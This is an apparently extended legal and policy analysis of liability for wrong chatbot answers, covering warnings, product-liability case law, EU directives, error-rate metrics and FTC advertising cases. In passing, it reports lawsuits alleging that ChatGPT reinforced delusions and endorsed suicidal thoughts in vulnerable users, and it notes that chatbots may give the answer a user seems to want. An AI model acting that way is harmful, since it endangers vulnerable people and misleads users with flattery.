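A warning can also be evidence that a developer took care. The Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour, and the Hangzhou court did the same for the developer that Liang sued. That makes sense if the warning prevents harm, which requires people to act on it.

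In an invented example, a chatbot answers a million questions a year about medicine doses and gets 1% of them wrong. If a notice leads one user in ten to check, 9,000 people still act on a wrong dose. If the developer instead compares each dose with a medical reference and catches 80% of the errors, only 2,000 wrong answers reach users. A developer that knows most users ignore its notice can hardly count it as protection for those users, and has to consider what else it could do at a reasonable cost.

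The FTC staff take a similar approach to links in advertisements. Companies can monitor how many people click through to a disclosure, and if people don't click, the company needs another way to inform them. Chatbot developers have far better data than most advertisers because they can see how often users open a source or ask a follow-up question. The FTC attributed to Anthropic a finding that consumers accept more than 90% of AI output without checking, which suggests that at least one developer has studied whether users check.

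The Georgia court's objection to Walters, that knowing one can make mistakes is not negligence, applies less clearly to a developer that knows its chatbot keeps giving the old capital gains tax rate and could fix this cheaply. That developer knows about a specific, repeated error, while a newspaper knows only that it will print some errors. To win, a claimant would still need the kind of evidence Walters did not produce, such as what rival developers do about the same errors and how much it costs them.

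Goldman worries that OpenAI is so large that it in effect sets the industry standard, and so will always meet it. But American courts can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of the industry didn't provide them either. A user who ignored a clear warning might still recover less, because courts often reduce damages when the claimant was also careless.

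### Could a mandatory warning protect companies?

Some people who want better consumer protection are wary of compulsory warnings. If the state prescribes a notice, a company that displays it can say that it told users what the law required and that any loss is their own fault.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the federal law on cigarette warnings barred smokers from claiming under state law that cigarette advertising should have carried further warnings. Smokers could still sue for fraud and broken promises. A federal law on chatbot warnings could have a similar effect, depending on how Congress worded it.

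The European Union directive does not apply to contract terms that reflect mandatory legal provisions, and the CMA describes a similar British exemption for both terms and notices. A disclaimer that a company chose to write can therefore be reviewed for fairness, but the same words might be exempt if a statute required them. The exemption should be narrow, so a law requiring the words "answers may be wrong" would not protect an extra sentence in which the company refused to pay for errors.

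The usual reply is that the statute can rule out the notice as a defence. Congress did roughly this in 1986, when it required warnings on smokeless tobacco and added that the law relieved nobody of liability under state law. In negligence cases, the British rule that knowing about a notice does not by itself mean accepting the risk has a similar effect.

Such a clause can allow a claim to proceed, but it cannot easily stop the notice from affecting the result. A court deciding whether an answer misled people has to consider what those people knew, including anything they learned from a compulsory notice. It would be strange for a legislature to require a notice so that users understand the risk, and then order courts to assume that they did not understand it. A more workable clause would provide that displaying the notice does not *by itself* show that users understood it, that they were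 careless to rely on the answer, or that the company took care. The company would then need evidence that people had noticed the notice and acted on it.

This also partly answers AEI's point about incentives. If only an effective warning can help a company in court, the company has a reason to find out whether users take notice of its warnings. If no warning could help, it would have little reason to do more than display the required words.

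## Is a wrong answer a defect in a product?

Under strict product liability, a producer may have to pay for harm from a defect even if it took every care, which avoids many of the arguments about carelessness and disclaimers. A family harmed by a chatbot's answer would want to use this rule, but courts developed it for physical things and have long refused to apply it to the information those things carry.

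### Mushrooms, a flight chart and horseradish

The best-known American case refusing to treat wrong information as a product defect is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Two mushroom collectors used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

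The court ruled for Putnam. It said that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. It feared that strict liability for ideas would deter people from sharing them. The collectors proposed limiting liability to books that teach dangerous physical activities, but the court saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life.

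The collectors also argued that Putnam should at least have warned readers that the book was incomplete or unchecked. The court replied that a publisher could not know what to warn about without investigating the text, and it had just held that publishers have no duty to investigate.

Their better argument relied on flight charts, which several courts had treated as products. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), an off-duty airline pilot flying his father and son in a small plane decided to land at Martinsburg, West Virginia. Jeppesen's chart showed a full instrument landing system there, but the airport lacked the beam that guides a plane's descent. The plane hit a ridge, and all three died. Jeppesen argued that its charts were a service. Another federal appeals court replied that Jeppesen mass-produced them, unlike an architect who draws plans for one client. The court added that Jeppesen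 could insure against accidents as a cost of production.

In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit accepted the rulings that treated charts as products but distinguished the mushroom guide from them. It compared a chart to a compass, and the guide to a book on how to use a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

The EU's Court of Justice reached much the same result as *Winter* in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service that the newspaper merely carried, and it concerned the use of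 horseradish rather than the newspaper itself. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as carelessness. On this reasoning, Jeppesen's chart might not have been defective either, since its error concerned an airport rather than the chart itself.

### Is a chatbot more like the book or the chart?

A chatbot's answer has much in common with the mushroom guide. It consists of sentences, and the same software answers questions about exercise, marriage and how to live. The worry about deterring speech also applies, because a developer that had to pay for every injury might stop its chatbot from discussing health at all.

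An aeronautical chart is a better comparison than Putnam's book when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child of a certain weight. The parent wants a figure from a table and will use it much as a pilot uses the height of a ridge. The developer also differs from Putnam, which resold somebody else's text, because it builds and tests the system that composes the answer and can change it the next day. A company that already measures its model's errors on health questions has a weak argument that it would have to investigate before it knew what to warn about.

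*Unsettled Law* (2024) suggests that interactivity may separate chatbots from books. Judges in the book cases asked whether a book served its purpose of being readable, not whether it was accurate. A chatbot adapts to each user and may give the answer that user seems to want. This makes its answers less like a book but not clearly more like a product, because Davis distinguished mass-produced charts from data tailored to a client. An answer about one child's dose looks tailored, but millions of people use the same model, and nobody at the company tailors its answers.

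Of the three comparisons, the chart seems closest to an answer about a medicine dose, while the book is closer to advice about a marriage. Since one chatbot gives both, a court would have to either sort answers by subject, which the Ninth Circuit refused to do with instruction books, or ask whether the claimant objects to the software's design or to an idea in its answers.

### American rulings on chatbots

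A federal judge in Florida took the second approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that American courts have typically viewed software as a service. The judge still refused to dismiss the strict liability claim over the app's design and rejected the company's categorical argument about software, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). But she treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expression within it.

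Under that distinction, a parent who complained only that an answer was wrong might lose, but might win by complaining that the developer had released a chatbot that gives doses without checking them. The evidence of harm would be the same wrong answer in both cases.

At that early stage, the judge was also not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, as the newsletter writer scenarica notes in *the warning label*. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have rejected Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, as a defence for chatbots.

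More rulings are likely. The National Law Review reports that a California court coordinated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs mostly object to how ChatGPT responded to vulnerable users, for example by reinforcing delusions or endorsing suicidal thoughts, rather than to factual mistakes.

A Florida pastor brought the suit closest to the case of the wrong dose. He alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, as Law360 reports in *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. According to scenarica, OpenAI responded that it never designed ChatGPT to replace a healthcare provider and pointed to the warnings in its terms. In separate suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according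 to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### The American duty to warn

If a chatbot is a product, inadequate warnings can make it defective even when nothing else is wrong with it. American manufacturers generally have to warn users about foreseeable dangers that are not obvious. California has two versions of this duty. Under strict liability, the manufacturer must warn of risks it knew about or could have discovered from the best scientific knowledge of the time. Under negligence, the claimant must show that a reasonably careful manufacturer would have given the warning. Claimants usually allege both, and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has a separate count for each.

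Developers know that chatbots hallucinate, so they cannot easily claim that the risk was undiscoverable. They can claim that they warned users or that the risk is obvious. But a parent may realise that a chatbot can get a date wrong without realising that it can double a child's dose, and a warning that "AI can make mistakes" does not mention that specific risk. Developers could put a notice beside the dose advising the parent to check the leaflet because an overdose can damage the liver.

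The family will find it harder to prove that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but California courts generally do not. If parents rarely read notices, the developer can argue that a better notice would have made no difference. Evidence that users ignore warnings therefore weakens the family's claim, even though it also weakens the developer's claim to have taken care.

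The family would have a stronger case if it argued that the chatbot's design was defective. A chatbot that checked each dose against a medical reference would have protected the child whether or not the parent read a warning. Many courts also hold that a warning does not excuse a danger that the manufacturer could reasonably have designed out of the product.

### Software under the EU's new directive

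The European Union has replaced its 1985 product liability law with the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 law, which did not mention software.

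The new directive expressly defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's phone or on the company's servers, and its recitals list AI systems as an example. Free products count if a company supplies them commercially. The directive exempts open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity, but the exemption does not apply if a company supplies the software in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. DeepSeek told the Italian authorities that its service was free and open-source, but that would therefore not be enough to exempt it.

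But under recital 13 information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The directive does not specify whether a chatbot's answer is part of the software's operation or merely information. AI companies might argue that it is information, as in *Krone*. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU over their AI models*, Bertuzzi (2024) anticipates this argument and replies that *Krone* was a much simpler case about a newspaper. He adds that a model built into another product might count as a "related service", like live traffic data in a navigation system. That would help someone hurt by a car with a faulty AI component, but not someone using a chatbot on its own.

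The most detailed answer so far is the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). The institute, a non-profit association of lawyers, informally advised the EU while it was drafting the directive. The institute would first decide whether a company supplies software or a service by identifying who uses the software, meaning who chooses it, decides when to run it, enters the input and first checks the output. Someone who drives their own car does the equivalent things, whereas a taxi passenger leaves them to the driver. People who type questions into a chatbot are like someone driving their own car, so the chatbot is a product. A tax adviser who drafts advice with the same chatbot is providing a service, because the adviser uses the software on the client's behalf.

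The European Law Institute adapts the horseradish case to distinguish software from information. In its version, someone posts a recipe on a social network that gives the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes.

- If the network's AI system merely displays the post, the platform gets the same protection as a newspaper.
- If the system writes its own recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable, because the AI system's own function caused the injury.
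- If correct recipes are available but faulty training makes the system select only the one with the longest time, the platform is liable again.

This approach makes sense of recital 13, whose examples are all things that exist before any software displays them. Oddly, though, a company might escape liability if its chatbot copied a wrong dose word for word from a website, but not if the chatbot combined three websites into the same wrong dose, even though the child's injury would be identical. But when the dose is quoted, the parent can at least identify the author and perhaps sue. The institute calls its approach tentative, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

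### Why a lost refund does not count

Even when a product is defective, the Product Liability Directive provides compensation only for certain harms: death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It also covers financial losses that follow from one of these harms, such as wages lost while recovering from an injury.

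Pure economic loss, meaning lost money without harm to a person's body, property or data, does not count. Moffatt paid too much for his flights and the seller of shares paid a tax penalty, but neither suffered any such harm. Both would need another basis for a claim, such as negligent misrepresentation.

The restriction follows from the directive's definition of a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. An airline chatbot that gets the refund rules wrong is useless or worse, but it is not unsafe. The European Law Institute warns that treating a lack of usefulness as a defect would open the way to claims for purely financial losses. A practical concern is that a wrong dose injures the few people who take it, while a wrong tax rate could cost a million people money at once, whether or not the developer was careless. Still, the directive does not cover many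 of the errors that chatbots make about money, travel and consumer rights.

### What users can expect under their contract

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) gives consumers rights, even if they have not been injured, when digital content or a digital service does not "conform", meaning that it falls short of what the trader promised or what the consumer could reasonably expect. The directive covers services that consumers pay for and most services they get in return for personal data, so it probably covers most free chatbots. It would not have helped a customer like Moffatt, whose contract was for a flight, not the chatbot.

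A chatbot must match its description in the contract. It must also meet objective standards, even if the contract does not mention them. These require it to be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of its type, and to have the qualities and performance that are normal for that type and that a consumer can reasonably expect, given the nature of the service and public statements such as advertising.

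Consumers cannot expect perfect accuracy, since every chatbot makes mistakes, but they can compare one chatbot with others. Forum AI found a wide gap in error rates, so a user of one of the worst chatbots could argue that its performance was below normal. This comparison is less useful if all chatbots are poor at something. For example, if each got a tenth of medicine doses wrong, that would be normal performance. A court might then rely on fitness for purpose instead, because people normally ask chatbots about health, and a chatbot with that error rate is arguably unfit to answer health questions.

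Under Article 8(5), a trader can supply a service below the objective standards only if, when the consumer enters the contract, the trader tells them specifically which characteristic falls short and they expressly and separately accept it. Ticking a separate box can be enough, but accepting the general terms is not. Otherwise, any company could lower the standard by adding a sentence to its terms, and the standard would protect only people who read them. A separate choice draws the consumer's attention to the shortfall while they can still go elsewhere.

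The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not meet these conditions, because it doesn't identify a particular shortfall and users don't have to accept it. Few companies would want to publish a notice that met them, such as "This chatbot gets medicine doses wrong more often than similar services", with a box for the user to tick.

A developer could reply that chatbots normally make occasional mistakes, so there is no shortfall for the consumer to accept. This is probably right for ordinary errors at ordinary rates, but then the general warning adds little to the developer's defence under this directive. If the chatbot performs worse than normal, the warning is not enough. Article 8(5) also has a weakness, because people tick boxes without reading them almost as readily as they accept terms.

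### The wrong dose under both directives

Suppose a developer launches a new chatbot in Europe in January 2027. A parent with a paid subscription asks it how much paracetamol to give a child, and it answers with double the correct dose. The parent follows the answer for several days, and the child needs hospital treatment for liver damage.

The Product Liability Directive covers this kind of injury, even though the child never used the chatbot. Under the European Law Institute's approach, the chatbot is a product and the dose it stated is its own output, unless it merely displayed someone else's text.

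The family would then have to show a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. A court would probably find a defect here, because the correct dose is in every packet's leaflet, parents predictably ask this question, and the developer could have checked the answer against a reference. The developer would argue that nobody can expect a general chatbot to be free of errors, and the directive does provide that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A court might not find a defect if the error concerned a rare interaction between two drugs.

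If the family's claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, possibly including its test results. If technical complexity still makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume that it exists once the family shows that it is likely. The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but developers have published research on hallucinations for years.

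The developer's disclaimers would not help it much. Under recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person. The developer could argue that the parent caused the injury by not reading the leaflet. The European Law Institute notes that each country has its own rules on causation when a person acts on software's output. The directive allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but here the injured person is the child. The parent appears to be a third party, whose carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the child. National law might still let the developer recover part of the money from the parent.

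(For a chatbot already on the market before 9 December 2026, there would be another dispute. A software update counts as a new product if it substantially modifies the old one, which can require that it create a new hazard or increase the risk. A developer could therefore argue that a safer model leaves its chatbot under the 1985 law.)

Under the Digital Content Directive, the parent would claim as a subscriber. One wrong answer might not show that the whole service falls short, but because the chatbot is a continuing service, the developer has to prove that it conformed. The parent could require the developer to fix the problem. If the developer did not, the parent could claim a price reduction or, if the shortfall was serious enough, end the contract. These remedies are worth little compared with a hospital bill. National law determines whether the parent can also claim damages for breach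 of contract.

If the parent had noticed the error before giving the medicine, they would have no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because nobody would have been harmed. The parent could still use the Digital Content Directive to demand a chatbot that gets children's doses right.

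## What a reliability figure means and when it may be advertised

A parent who wants to show that a chatbot gets medicine doses wrong more often than its competitors needs an error rate for each chatbot, and so does a developer that wants to advertise that its chatbot gets them wrong less often. But "95% accurate" can refer to several different measurements, and a chatbot may do well on one and badly on another.

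### Four measures

Suppose a tester asks two chatbots the same 100 tax questions. Chatbot A answers them all and gets 80 right. Chatbot B declines to answer 30, gets 66 right and gets 4 wrong. Chatbot A gives every answer a confidence score of 80%, and Chatbot B gives every answer a score of 70%.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers as a share of all questions | 80% | 66% |
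| Hallucination rate | False answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 4% |
| Abstention rate | Questions declined as a share of all questions | 0% | 30% |
| Calibration error | Gap between stated confidence and the share of given answers that were right | 0 points | 24 points |

A is more accurate and better calibrated, but B hallucinates less. Both developers could truthfully advertise an advantage, A's that its chatbot is more accurate and B's that its chatbot makes a fifth as many mistakes. B is probably better for someone filling in a tax return, because they would check a government website if the chatbot refused to answer, but would copy a wrong rate onto the form.

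An accuracy figure also depends on whether it counts all questions or only those the chatbot answered. B was right in 94% of the answers it gave, so its developer might also claim that it is "94% accurate". A hallucination rate means little without the abstention rate, since a chatbot that refused every question would never hallucinate.

Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Confidence varies from answer to answer, so researchers group answers into bands by confidence and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. If a chatbot gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 40 are right, its accuracy is 80% and the gap is 10 points. If it gives another 50 with 60% confidence and 30 are right, there is no gap. The expected calibration error is the average gap over all 100 answers, which is 5 points.

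A low calibration error does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful. Chatbot A has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help users find the 20 wrong answers because every answer has the same 80% score. B's large error comes from underconfidence, which leads users to check some answers needlessly, whereas overconfidence could lead to a tax penalty.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, also measured how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet. These figures are impressive, but each model made fewer than ten errors. Rewording the request for a score, with the answer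 held fixed, moved the scores of between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

Training a model to be a chatbot may make its calibration worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested 30 openly available models, most of them now old, in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026). The versions trained to follow instructions had an average calibration error of 29 points, compared with 19 for the versions without that training.

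### One model, several error rates

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend items from three catalogues: films, local businesses and toys sold on Amazon. For each catalogue, every model received the recent history of about 300 users and suggested ten items per user. Ravikumar then counted the suggestions that were not in the catalogue.

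Depending on the model, 0.6% to 2.7% of the films were missing, as were 11.6% to 38.7% of the local businesses and 49.3% to 61.0% of the toys. Some of the missing toys may exist outside Amazon's list, but a shopper could not have bought them on Amazon. The models also worked from memory, and a shop whose recommender searches the catalogue should do much better.

Ravikumar suspects that the models had memorised famous film titles, which appear all over the web, but that the names of obscure toys were rare in their training text. That fits Kalai and Vempala's theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text.

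A single figure for one of these models would therefore depend mostly on the mix of questions. Suppose a model invents answers to 1% of questions about films and 50% of questions about toys. If nine tenths of the test is about films and the rest is about toys, its overall rate is 5.9%. If the test is split evenly, the rate is 25.5%. Both rates are accurate, and a company would have reason to advertise the lower one.

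Calibration depended on the catalogue as well. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of suggestions that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to over 99%. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. Models could also rank differently on accuracy and calibration. On films, Llama 3.3 suggested fewer titles missing from the catalogue than GPT-OSS (0.6% against 2.7%) but had the larger calibration error (20 points against 14), because it was almost always right and its stated confidence was too low. Ravikumar is cautious about ranking the models within one catalogue, where most of the differences are small.

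The method of marking had as large an effect as the choice of catalogue. Marking involves deciding, for example, whether "Se7en" is the same film as the catalogue's "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)". A common matching rule accepts a title if it contains all the words of a shorter catalogue entry. Under that rule, only about 6% of the toys in a hand-checked sample were missing from the catalogue, whereas the human checker found that about 51% were. Ravikumar instead used an AI judge, which got about a fifth of the individual toys wrong but came close to the human's overall rate because its mistakes in the two directions largely cancelled out.

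Marking errors can also make a model look less accurate than it is. When Meyer and colleagues inspected the answers that their automatic marking had rejected, many were right. For example, one answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. Correcting the marking and excluding one disputed question about the origin of French fries raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. This removed roughly a third of the apparent errors. But the audit could only raise the scores, because the researchers did not look for wrong answers that had been marked right.

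### The model's score and its users' score

Even a well-graded test usually measures the model alone, using complete questions written by experts. People at home leave out details and misread replies. An Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), measured how much difference this makes.

The researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios to work through. Each participant had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

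Given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in an average of 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The chatbot users did no better on either measure than participants who had chosen their own source.

The researchers attribute the gap to the interaction between people and chatbots, and found that neither standard medical tests nor simulated patients predicted it. A developer that advertised "identifies 95% of conditions" would have had good evidence about its model, but many readers would have taken the claim to mean that they would probably find out what was wrong with them. FTC staff expect evidence for every reasonable reading of an advertisement, so the developer would also have needed a trial with users.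 The claim would also have left out a weaker result. A patient mostly needs to know whether to call an ambulance or wait, and even the models alone got that right little more than half the time.

These models are now old, so the 34.5% is not an estimate for current chatbots. Newer ones have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking about symptoms the user has not mentioned. That could narrow the gap, but better scores on medical exams would not show that it had, because the models in the trial already had the medical knowledge they needed.

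### Evidence before the claim

A company must have evidence for a claim before making it, so advertising a number without evidence can break American law even if later tests confirm the number. How much evidence is enough depends on factors such as what experts in the field would consider reasonable, the harm if the claim is false and the cost of testing. Two FTC cases about AI products show what the agency looks for.

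DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called a robot lawyer, which wrote legal demand letters and started cases in small claims court. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's January 2025 order, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, required the company to pay $193,000 and write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

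The order also covers any future claim about how well DoNotPay's professional services perform. The company needs tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate. It must keep the evidence behind each claim and any tests or complaints that cast doubt on it. Requiring it to keep unfavorable results helps against a company that runs ten tests and advertises the best one.

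EPIC asked the FTC to make DoNotPay warn customers that its legal advice might be inaccurate, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for compulsory audits. The FTC (2025) declined both requests because it considered the ban on unsupported claims enough. DoNotPay must therefore have evidence for any reliability figure it publishes, but it doesn't have to publish one. As a side effect, a company that publishes honest test results for a good chatbot takes on a legal risk that a competitor that publishes no figures avoids.

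Workado sold a detector that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. That figure came from tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC alleges that the company had neither built nor tested the model inside the detector. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text, the students' best result was 74.5%. Their results were public, so Workado could have found this lower figure in the same place as the higher one.

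The complaint also gives 53.2% as the share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model recognised. In its press release of April 2025, the FTC called 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", which is a different measure. If half the test texts were AI-written and both numbers come from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly to reach 74.5% overall. The error rate on human texts matters to a student wrongly accused of cheating, and it can be low even when the error rate on AI texts is high. The FTC's mistake suggests how easily these measures are confused, but its case does not depend on the mislabelled figure, because 74.5% is also far below 98.3%.

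The FTC gave the order final approval by a vote of 3–0. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that this evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Timeliness could be the hardest requirement for a chatbot to meet, because developers replace models every few months and last year's test was of a different product. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. A buyer who read such a description would have seen that the evidence was based on research abstracts, and might have realized that the claim might not hold for other kinds of writing.

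### Fewer than one in 100,000

The best-known dispute over an advertised hallucination rate arose in Texas and involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for summarising patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 and a rate of less than 0.001%, the same limit, for "critical" hallucinations.

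In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. According to the Texas Attorney General (2024), the investigation found that the rates Pieces had advertised were "likely inaccurate" and that the company had made deceptive claims. The announcement did not give a rate that Paxton's office considered correct.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that the company complained the announcement misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* notes that Pieces paid no penalty and that the agreement records its denial. So the case does not establish that the rate was false.

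Under the agreement, if Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). The article also mentions that Massachusetts warned companies in April 2024 that misrepresenting an AI system's reliability could break the state's consumer law.

A definition of "severe" would help a good deal. Pieces argued that it had spent years developing its own classification of such errors because no industry-wide one existed. The unit also matters, because if the company counts errors per sentence and a typical summary has 20 sentences, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means an error in one summary in every 5,000.

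If Pieces meant summaries, we can calculate how many a company would have to check before it could make this claim. Let *p* be the true rate of severe errors. The chance that a randomly chosen summary has no severe error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out an error rate if it would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the upper limit on the severe error rate, at 95% confidence, after *n* checks without a severe error.

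With 300 clean checks, a company can claim an error rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 clean checks, or about 474,000 checks in total if one of them finds a severe error. A company that checked 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors could rule out only rates above 30 in 100,000, which is thirty times the advertised limit. It could truthfully advertise "no severe errors in 10,000 checked summaries", which is less impressive but shows the buyer how much evidence there is.

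Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so there were enough to check. Without AI screening, checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time doctor. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces had a second AI system screen randomly selected summaries for possible severe hallucinations and sent the ones it flagged to a physician.

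That is a sensible way to find errors, but finding none this way is weaker evidence because the physician never sees the errors that the screening system misses. If the system catches half of all severe errors, the company needs 600,000 clean checks instead of 300,000. The company also has to measure what share of errors the system catches, by having doctors read a large sample of the summaries it did not flag. The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. If a software update causes the same mistake at one hospital for a week, a sample from other weeks or hospitals would miss it.

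None of this proves that Pieces lacked the evidence, and the settlement left that question open. A regulator enforcing a substantiation rule does not need to find the true rate. It can ask how many outputs the company checked, who checked them and how many errors the checkers would have missed, then calculate whether those checks support the advertised rate.

### Could chatbots have an official label?

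In the United States, a new car's label gives a fuel economy figure from a test that the Environmental Protection Agency prescribes. Carmakers run most of the tests, and the agency repeats some. In 2012 its checks led Hyundai and Kia to lower the figures for about 900,000 cars. Few drivers get exactly the mileage on the label, but buyers can use it to compare two cars because both went through the same test.

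Official tests can also give misleading results. In 2018, after a challenge by Dyson, the EU's General Court annulled the energy label for vacuum cleaners because the official test used an empty dust container, although the law required measurements that reflected normal use. The Oxford researchers make a similar complaint about medical exams. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A chatbot company could likewise send questions that resemble those in the official test to a larger and more expensive model than its customers usually get.

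A test for chatbots would be harder to design than either. A chatbot has an error rate for every subject, whereas a car has one fuel consumption figure per driving cycle, and Ravikumar's results show that the error rate in one subject may indicate little about the rate in another. Right answers also change with each government budget and differ between countries. If the questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not. An official test that gave no credit for "I don't know" would reward guessing, the flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in existing tests.

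Developers should not run the test alone, because they have a stake in the result. Private testers such as Forum AI have useful experience, but a company whose label depends on the result would want to know who pays them. Under the EU's AI Act, whose accuracy duties apply only to high-risk systems, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, and a standards body could write the rules for grading the answers. Authorities that already know the answers would be better placed to write the questions. A tax authority has the correct rates, and a medicines regulator has the approved doses. Confining the test to questions like these and excluding disputed political ones would reduce the danger of creating an official version of the truth.

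The testers would need to draw a fresh sample each time from a large, secret pool of questions. They should use ordinary consumer accounts and not announce the test. A useful result might be: "In October, this chatbot gave wrong answers to 6% of 2,000 questions about income tax and declined to answer another 10%." The margin of error on the 6% would be about one point either way, small enough to tell a good chatbot from a poor one.

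Somebody would still have to mark the answers. Testing ten chatbots on 2,000 questions four times a year produces 80,000 answers a year in one subject, too many for a small team of experts. AI judges could mark most of them, but Forum AI's judges disagreed with its human experts 14% of the time, more than twice the error rate in this example. Questions with a single number as the answer would reduce that problem, since a computer can compare two tax rates without judging prose. But they would also make the test narrower, because it could miss a chatbot that states the right rate and then applies it to the wrong year.

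## Do general warnings change what people do?

A general warning needs no test questions and nobody to mark the answers. A developer can add "AI can make mistakes" to a chatbot in an afternoon, and a regulator can see at a glance whether it has done so. That probably helps to explain why Italy's competition authority, India's IT ministry and New York's legislature all turned to one. The argument for making such a warning compulsory has five premises:

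1. People think chatbots are more reliable than they are.
2. People will notice a warning if the chatbot displays one.
3. They will understand what it means for the answer they are reading.
4. They will act on it, by checking answers or accepting fewer of them.
5. They will make better decisions as a result.

The argument depends on all five. The fifth does not follow from the fourth, because people who become warier of every answer will reject good answers along with bad ones.

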